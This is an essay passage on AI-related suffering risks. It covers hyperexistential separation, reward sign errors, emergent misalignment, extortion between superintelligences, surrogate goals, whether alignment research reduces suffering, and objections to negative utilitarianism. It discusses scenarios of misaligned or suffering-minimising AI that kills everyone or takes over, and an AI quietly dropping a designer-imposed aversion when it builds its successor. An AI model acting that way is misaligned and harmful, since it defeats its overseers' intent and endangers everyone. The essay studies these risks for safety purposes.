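Yudkowsky's proposal addresses errors that nobody catches in time. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI that produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Under his principle of *hyperexistential separation*, developers should choose designs in which no simple error leads to such an outcome. An AI that contains a complete formula for human values fails this requirement, because a single sign error could make it work against those values and cause one.

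To produce an outcome worse than death, an AI has to pick out particular and very unusual states of the world, and Yudkowsky thinks developers can avoid giving it the information it needs to do so. Most simple goals would only kill everyone. Developers can't guard against extinction in the same way, because an AI powerful enough to save the world would probably destroy it if someone removed its internal limits. They can only prevent the errors that would lead to extinction.

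The suggested design is a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs and avoids affecting the world in ways its operators haven't approved. It would therefore avoid torturing people without needing to know that torture is especially bad. If its goal were reversed, it might do terrible damage, but it would have no special reason to torture people rather than, say, make paperclips.

Sotala and Gloor recommend separation, among other measures, but it fits poorly with their worry about indifferent AIs, since an AI that knows nothing about suffering is indifferent to it. Limits on an AI's outside effects would stop it from building large numbers of suffering robots, but might not cover subroutines and simulations inside its own computers. A device that detects suffering could help with this, but it would also give an AI with reversed goals the information that Yudkowsky wants to withhold.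 Separation seems the better choice for early systems with narrow tasks, because developers can also forbid large simulations, but it is a much weaker plan for an AI that runs the economy.

Today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of torture and hell, so developers can't realistically keep them ignorant of what people fear most. Yudkowsky's page does allow for an AI that learns from examples labelled by humans, provided that the labellers give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label. The AI might then know that torture is worse than death without having a goal that distinguishes them. The OpenAI accident shows why the labels matter. The raters had instructions to give one kind of text very low ratings, so the reversed reward trained the model to produce it.

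With uniform labels, the AI would still have the knowledge, and Yudkowsky warns that simple errors might connect that knowledge to its goals in other ways. Betley and colleagues found that training models narrowly on insecure code also affected their behavior on unrelated subjects, which gives this worry some support. Separation can perhaps guide how developers reward a language model, but it can't provide the wide margin Yudkowsky wanted.

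### Extortion and surrogate goals

An AI's concern about suffering can also cause suffering if a rival that doesn't share the concern exploits it. Suppose one superintelligence's only goal is to minimise suffering and another's is to make paperclips. The paperclip AI threatens to create a trillion tortured minds unless its rival hands over a galaxy. If the threat would cause more suffering than the suffering minimiser could prevent with the galaxy, the minimiser has a reason to give it up. The paperclip AI doesn't value torture for its own sake, and makes the threat only because its rival would do almost anything to prevent the torture.

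A rival could threaten to cause suffering in order to extort an AI that minimises it, and this is the danger behind Sotala and Gloor's warning about fallback goals. If the AI always gives in, it loses resources and invites more threats, but if it sometimes refuses, the rival may carry out a threat to prove it is serious. DiGiovanni reports the hypothesis that agents willing to cause massive suffering to achieve their goals are the most likely foreseeable source of s-risks.

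Any AI with human values could also be extorted, because it would hate some outcomes more than others. Yudkowsky notes that the outcome it hates most makes the most effective threat. A pure suffering minimiser is an unusually easy target because everyone knows what it cares about and it values nothing else. An AI with no powerful rivals would be safe from extortion, at least until it encountered an alien civilisation.

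Tobias Baumann has proposed surrogate goals as a defence against threats to cause suffering. Developers give the AI an extra aversion to something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact size, and make it as strong as the AI's aversion to whatever a rival might otherwise threaten. The rival can then get just as much by threatening to make spheres. If negotiations fail and the rival carries out its threat, the result is platinum spheres instead of tortured minds. This works only if the rival knows about the aversion and believes it is real, and if threatening to make spheres is at least as easy and effective as threatening people.

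Yudkowsky considers a very similar decoy. The AI regards a piece of paper with a certain code on it as the worst thing in existence, so extortion or a sign error would lead to nothing worse than a lot of paper. But nobody would make the paper if the AI didn't object to it, and a sufficiently clever AI might realise this and leave the aversion out when it designs its successor. One possible repair is to choose something that would occasionally happen anyway. Developers would then have to set the strength of the aversion so that the AI normally spends little effort on preventing it.

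This objection to surrogate goals has a partial answer. An AI that expects threats has a reason to keep its surrogate goal, because the goal diverts threats from what the AI really cares about. The AI loses that reason if it can reliably refuse to give in, but then extortion is no longer worth attempting. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on these questions in game theory and decision theory. They also think separation would help, since a rival has less to threaten an AI with if the AI doesn't distinguish torture from other bad outcomes.

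### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

All this makes it unclear whether people who want less suffering should support alignment research. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014) leaves open whether an AI under human control would cause more suffering than an uncontrolled one. The version hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, last updated in 2019, gives openly made-up estimates in arbitrary units. An uncontrolled AI gets −80 for painful experiments and simulations, while a controlled one gets −60, because human empathy would make some of them gentler. But the controlled AI also gets −15 for sadists with access to computing power, and −100 for simulations that people would value for their own sake, such as games with conscious monsters.

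Tomasik's figures total −210 for the uncontrolled AI and −228.2 for the controlled one. The difference means little, because the controlled AI's total includes +50 for ways of reducing suffering that nobody has yet imagined, and raising that guess to +70 would reverse the order. Tomasik warned of "huge error bars" and elsewhere in the essay called controlled AI more likely good than bad. He gave work on AI control only 4 out of 10 as a project for people who want to reduce suffering. He gave 10 to research into which outcome is worse and to safety work aimed specifically at suffering.

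Tomasik's near-miss essay compares the effect of alignment research on the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, and zero again with perfect research. More research therefore raises the risk up to some point and lowers it afterwards, but nobody knows where that point is. Models trained on human writing already reflect human values to some extent, so abandoning alignment research now would probably not bring the risk back to zero.

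The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. An AI with slightly wrong values might still avoid the worst agony, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would rule out simulating it. Tomasik therefore prefers research on avoiding near misses to a general increase or decrease in alignment research.

Gloor had reached a similar position in 2016. The Foundational Research Institute had at first focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good for people who wanted to reduce suffering. Gloor came to think this question mattered less than it had seemed, because AI safety covers many kinds of work and people can choose the kinds that make the worst outcomes less likely. A year later, Sotala and Gloor were more positive about the field in general. They argued that work on aligning AI with human values seems likely to reduce vast suffering, since most people oppose such suffering.

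Gloor was more cautious in 2018. Gloor thought alignment work done with little thought for the worst outcomes would be roughly neutral or slightly positive, because the suffering that a compassionate AI prevents must be weighed against the danger of near misses. Work done with strong concern for those outcomes would be strongly positive. By then Gloor favoured corrigibility, which gives people longer to notice mistakes, and AIs that do what a human overseer would choose after thinking for a very long time. Gloor also thought it promising to start with a low-impact AI that makes the world more stable without representing human values in full. Gloor expected many safety researchers to prefer such robust methods anyway, unless they felt strong pressure to finish quickly.

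Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that there is no clear consensus on whether human control of AI would mean less suffering. Tomasik puts the probability at 52%.

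## Objections from other moral views, and the replies

The case for steering AI away from the worst outcomes combines four claims: severe suffering has moral priority, very bad futures are likely enough that preventing them should come first, aiming to prevent the worst cases does more good than aiming at a good future, and people who hold other values can accept this aim. Critics dispute all four. The claims also depend on one another. For example, someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight needs a more pessimistic forecast to reach the same conclusion.

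### Severe suffering has priority

Ord's utopia examples challenge the views that only suffering matters and that it would be right to sacrifice a utopia to prevent a pinprick. Many people hold a milder view, such as that no amount of happiness could outweigh a million people in extreme agony. Ord uses a continuity argument against these milder views.

Pains can be ranked by intensity from agony down to a pinprick, with neighbours barely distinguishable. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. For example, if there are 100 steps and each at most doubles the badness, the agony of a million people is no worse than about 1.3 × 10³⁶ pinpricks (2¹⁰⁰ million). If a happy year outweighs one pinprick, and both pinpricks and happy years add up, some vast number of happy years outweighs the agony.

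Anyone who resists this has to accept a sharp break somewhere. It could be that one pain is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, that one extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse, or that happiness eventually stops adding value. Ord finds all of these unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting one. A cap on the value of happiness may be the easiest to accept, but anyone who caps the value of happiness and not the badness of suffering has assumed the asymmetry in dispute.

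Weak negative utilitarians avoid the argument because they allow enough happiness to outweigh any suffering. Ord asks what it means for suffering to count "more" when happiness and suffering have no common unit. To provide one, the video maker Benthamite proposes comparing the happiest brain that a fixed number of elementary particles could form with the one that would suffer most. That makes the claim coherent, although nobody could carry out the measurement.

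Ord's own suggestion for a common unit is how much an experience adds to or subtracts from a person's wellbeing. This leads to what Ord considers the main objection. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts triple, the trade scores 10 − 15 = −5, so it is morally wrong even though it would benefit everybody. People make such trades whenever they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to the theatre.

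This is a serious problem for a complete moral theory. It matters less when choosing a target for AI, because an AI could let people make such trades for themselves and still refuse to make some people suffer for the happiness of others.

Ord also asks people who feel that suffering comes first whether they would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Those who choose the second may care about the worst off, not about suffering as such. That would be a reason to give up negative utilitarianism, but most of the case for preventing astronomical suffering would remain, because the victims would be the worst off of all.

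In a reply to Ord, later revised (Knutsson 2016), the philosopher Simon Knutsson complains that Ord makes strong claims without pointing readers to published challenges. Knutsson also holds that positive wellbeing doesn't exist, a more radical view than most. Knutsson reports never having noticed an experience that deserved to be called better than neutral, and describes the main feeling after a major accomplishment as relief. If that is right, nobody in Ord's example gains 10 units of wellbeing. But most people would say they have had positive experiences, and Knutsson concedes that the dispute then comes down to basic judgments about what to call positive.

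### The charge that it would end all life

Critics of negative utilitarianism still raise R. N. Smart's 1958 objection more often than any other. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, anyone who could painlessly kill every sentient being would seem to have a duty to do so. Ord adds that on many versions of the theory, a murder is good for the victim and the best healthcare system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives.

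Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem. If someone could painlessly kill all 10 billion people in a paradise, each with a wellbeing of 80, and replace them with 10 billion others at 81, total wellbeing would rise from 800 billion to 810 billion. A classical utilitarian would have to approve unless another option did even better. A negative utilitarian would have no reason to do it, because nobody in the paradise suffers.

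Knutsson finds the classical version harder to accept. People sometimes think it right to kill to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker or a vet puts down an injured animal, but killing to make room for happier beings has no such precedent. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has nevertheless written warmly of a sky full of "blissful" robots replacing humanity, though Knutsson doesn't say Tännsjö thinks anyone should kill people to bring this about.

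The argument defends negative utilitarianism only against classical utilitarians. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the consequences can reject both theories. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has granted that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and has looked for new objections that have no such counterparts. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that the new objections have counterparts too, and that the counterparts are worse. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises negative utilitarianism by basing it on needs, so that it no longer requires anyone to end all sentient life.

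Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would ever be the best available act in practice. Pathogens and nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. An AI that wiped out humanity might then spread through space and create far more sentient beings, which a negative utilitarian would want to avoid. This reply offers some reassurance about human fanatics but much less about a superintelligence whose own goal is to minimise suffering, since that AI could kill everyone and then avoid creating more sentient beings.

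Gloor's 2018 answer relied on cooperation. Gloor accepted that preventing extinction from causes other than AI looks unpromising for people with downside-focused views, and might even be harmful by their own values. Nuclear war or a pandemic would most likely only delay the settlement of space. But preventing all such disasters would still make settlement perhaps 10–20% more likely, which would also raise the chance of astronomical suffering.

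Gloor held that people with suffering-focused views should not raise extinction risk. Gloor argued that morality includes both care for those who suffer and a duty to respect and cooperate with people who have other goals, and that hardly anyone wants extinction. People can also reduce future suffering without coming into conflict with everyone else.

The strategic argument for cooperation works well for people, who have to live with others and need their help. But a singleton, an AI with no rivals, doesn't need anyone's help and may have no strategic reason to cooperate. Its makers would have to build respect for other people's goals into its values.

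### Bad futures are likely enough to dominate

Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste assumes that settling space would be good. A civilisation able to do it could probably also give its members lives worth living. People want the future to go well for themselves and for others, and hardly anyone wants it to go badly.

Sotala and Gloor answer that people often fail to use technology for the good it could do. When they wrote, an estimated 795 million people were hungry while a third of all food went to waste. Better ships enabled the transatlantic slave trade, which carried nearly 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial farming helped raise the number of animals slaughtered for food to an estimated 68 billion in 2012. Bostrom has also come to argue that competition and evolution could gradually eliminate everything worth caring about.

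Ben West reads the same history more hopefully. In Sotala and Gloor's summary, West thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for factory farming if it became cheaper. The argument is convincing wherever the humane method is also the efficient one. West admits that efficiency could also lead to suffering, for instance in game worlds full of sentient characters.

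Carl Shulman's argument concerns matter arranged to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the same energy can produce as much of one as of the other, even a weak preference for pleasure could make pleasure outweigh suffering across the whole future. For example, a civilisation might devote 1% of its resources to optimised pleasure and 0.01% to optimised suffering, each a million times as intense as ordinary experience. If one unit is the suffering that would result from devoting all its resources to ordinary misery, the optimised pleasure is worth 10,000 units and the optimised suffering 100, while everything else can subtract at most about one.

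A classical utilitarian would welcome this future because its balance is about +9,900. But the optimised suffering alone is 100 times as great as if the entire civilisation were ordinarily miserable, and someone who counts suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness would put the balance slightly below zero. The argument therefore makes it less likely that suffering exceeds happiness, but does little to rule out astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor add that a singleton without compassion might create no optimised pleasure, and that others might create optimised suffering for extortion.

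There is some evidence that human minds are more prone to suffering than to happiness. Psychologists who reviewed many areas of research concluded that bad events affect people more than good ones do. On average, people never fully recover from disability or widowhood, but the boost from marriage or a new job fades almost completely. On the other hand, a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta found them more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. But people can judge their lives satisfying even if they often feel bad.

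How bad the future has to look for a view to be downside-focused also depends on the view's exchange rate between suffering and happiness. Gloor's rough threshold is 100 to 1, or perhaps 1,000 to 1, for the worst suffering against the best happiness that future technology might create. No one has experienced either, so ordinary pains and pleasures are a poor guide.

Gloor gives an evolutionary reason to think that extreme pleasure and extreme suffering might be equally intense. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, so natural selection made extreme pleasure hard to reach. There was less selection pressure to make extreme suffering hard to reach, since animals are unlikely to torture themselves. Suffering may therefore feel stronger than happiness because of how human brains evolved, and better technology could close the gap. Others reply that even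 perfect happiness would lack the moral urgency of agony.

Gloor had no principled estimates of the odds of different futures, but thought that extremely good outcomes looked much more likely than extremely bad ones, because future people would try to bring about the good ones, whereas the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. Gloor thought it reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as similarly likely. Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that reliable probabilities were impossible to give, and knew of nobody who had formally analysed the causes of suffering risks as a class.

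This is a large concession because it means the claim that bad futures should dominate people's priorities can't rest on their being the most likely, and needs the heavy weighting of suffering that Ord attacks. Gloor said that people who are very suffering-focused will act on even a tiny probability of such futures, so disagreements about the odds rarely decide what anyone does.

### Aiming at the worst cases works better

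In 2016, Gloor argued that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than reaching a very good one. For a utopia, the right people have to build the AI, know how to give it values, and describe those values correctly. They may also have to solve problems in decision theory and anticipate many obscure ways for the AI to fail. If there were four such conditions, each with an independent 70% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 24% of the time. Someone who wants only to avoid the worst outcomes can tolerate many other failures.

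But if an outcome is easy to avoid, people may avoid it anyway. What matters is how much an additional year of work changes the odds, and we can't determine that from the difficulty of building a utopia alone.

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill draws a different lesson from a similar difficulty. He argues that a surviving civilisation could easily miss most of the value within its reach, because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve half the value it could. The expected value is then 45% of the maximum. Eliminating extinction risk would raise it to 50%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%.

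MacAskill considers a mediocre future an enormous loss, while a strongly suffering-focused person would consider it close to a success if it contained little suffering. Both still agree that survival alone isn't enough. Gloor similarly argued in 2018 that, even on upside-focused views, improving the futures in which humanity survives is probably at least as important as preventing extinction, and that this priority holds up better if people are unsure about population ethics.

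A separate objection is that people may not be able to reduce suffering in the distant future. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, Baumann agrees that this is hard, since the future is difficult to predict and later generations may undo what people do now. But Baumann replies that the number of beings at stake compensates for the difficulty. If a project to help a million animals today has a 50% chance of success, the expected number helped is 500,000. For a project with a one-in-a-million chance of helping a trillion beings, the expected number is one million.

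The interviewer worried that such arithmetic could make people fanatical, because a large enough number can justify almost anything. Baumann agreed this was a danger and recommended taking speculative ideas seriously but not too seriously, while others continue to help farmed and wild animals now. This is sensible advice, but it means expected value alone can't justify the work, and there has to be an independent reason to think a project will help.

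Feedback is the hardest thing to get. An activist who campaigns for an animal welfare law learns whether it passes but, as Baumann points out, learns little about how to reduce suffering centuries from now. Projects can also backfire. Research on artificial sentience might make it easier to create minds that suffer, and a careless campaign could provoke a backlash or draw the subject into the culture war.

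Baumann therefore favours preparing future people to act, through more research and a larger community, as well as general improvements such as saner politics. As evidence, Baumann argues that early defenders of democracy and the rule of law did lasting good and could reasonably have expected to. But these examples were picked with hindsight, and Baumann says that Jesus's contemporaries probably saw him as one preacher among many.

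Baumann also thinks most suffering risks are probably ones that nobody has imagined. If so, broad preparation is easier to defend than any particular safeguard for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann is fairly sceptical even that people will settle space on a large scale, since Mars is a wasteland and Earth isn't running out of room. He focuses on it anyway because it could multiply the stakes by a million or a billion.

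### People with other values can accept it

Almost every moral view counts vast suffering as bad, but the views differ on whether it is worse than extinction.

| Moral view | What is wrong with vast suffering | How it compares with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | It lowers the balance of happiness over suffering | Worse only if suffering outweighs happiness across all time |
| Preference-based | The victims can't satisfy their wish to escape | Depends on whether creating satisfied people counts as a gain |
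| Rights-based | It may violate rights to autonomy or to freedom from needless suffering | No fixed ranking, since rights may not add up |

Some preference-based views count frustrated wishes as bad but see no gain in creating new people whose wishes come true. Their supporters can still oppose extinction because it kills people who want to live, but the loss of future generations gives them no further reason. Ord has said that people who hold rights-based views should put particular emphasis on preventing extinction. Gloor disagrees because these views usually treat doing harm as worse than failing to do good, so they give stronger reasons to oppose a future in which humanity violates rights on a vast scale than to fill the galaxy with happy people.

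Sotala doubts that anyone will settle such disputes to everyone's satisfaction, since they may rest on intuitions that come from genes or upbringing. Sotala would rather people cooperate on measures that reduce either extinction risk or suffering risk without increasing the other. The main examples are alignment research and efforts to prevent arms races. Gloor went further in 2016 and expected fail-safe measures to be good, or at worst unobjectionable, under virtually every other value system.

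However, cooperation would mean giving up some happiness. Suppose a classical utilitarian AI would have created 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a compromise leaves 85 and 1, using Gloor's guess of a 15% loss. The total rises from 50 to 75 for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, but it falls from 95 to 84 for a classical utilitarian, who needs some reason to agree. One reason is that nobody knows in advance whose values an AI will have, so each side can gain by promising to make concessions if the AI ends up with its values.

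The critic of Gloor's grouping also pointed out that people who share the label "downside-focused" can have conflicting aims. An absolute negative utilitarian might want to destroy the world, while a weak one might want humanity to survive and spread through space. Gloor replied that sabotage is a bad idea even between allies. Two people might both value creating happiness a tenth as much as reducing suffering, yet only one might be optimistic about the future, and no good would come of each trying to wreck the other's work.

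For the many people who are unsure which moral view is right, Gloor suggests imagining a moral parliament. Each view gets seats in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, and the delegates bargain. They would back work on AI safety that many views favour, and mostly avoid projects that set back one view's goals without greatly advancing another's. Gloor gives less weight to the rival method of following whichever view has the most at stake, because that would nearly always favour people who want a vast happy population.

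Another suggestion is to prevent extinction first and let wiser descendants decide what to do about suffering. Gloor thinks this has some merit but doesn't address the main danger. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will probably prevent the worst suffering anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures in which such people never get control.

People stop agreeing when they have to choose between the two risks. In the 2018 interview, Sotala imagined that some other disaster is about to kill everyone, and an AI that may not be properly aligned could prevent it. Suppose switching it on brings a 90% chance of a happy future worth 100 units, a 9% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance of a future containing 100 units of suffering. Leaving it off means certain extinction, which counts as zero.

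A classical utilitarian subtracts 1 unit of suffering from 90 units of good, gets +89, and switches the AI on. Someone who counts suffering 100 times as heavily gets 90 − 100 = −10 and leaves it off. At a weight of 90, the two options are equal. A lexical threshold negative utilitarian would refuse to switch it on even if the chance of the bad future were one in a billion. A defender of rights has to weigh the lives of everyone now alive against the risk of creating minds that can't escape torment. Sotala hoped that people would look together for an option that avoids this choice, but gave no rule for choosing if no such option exists.
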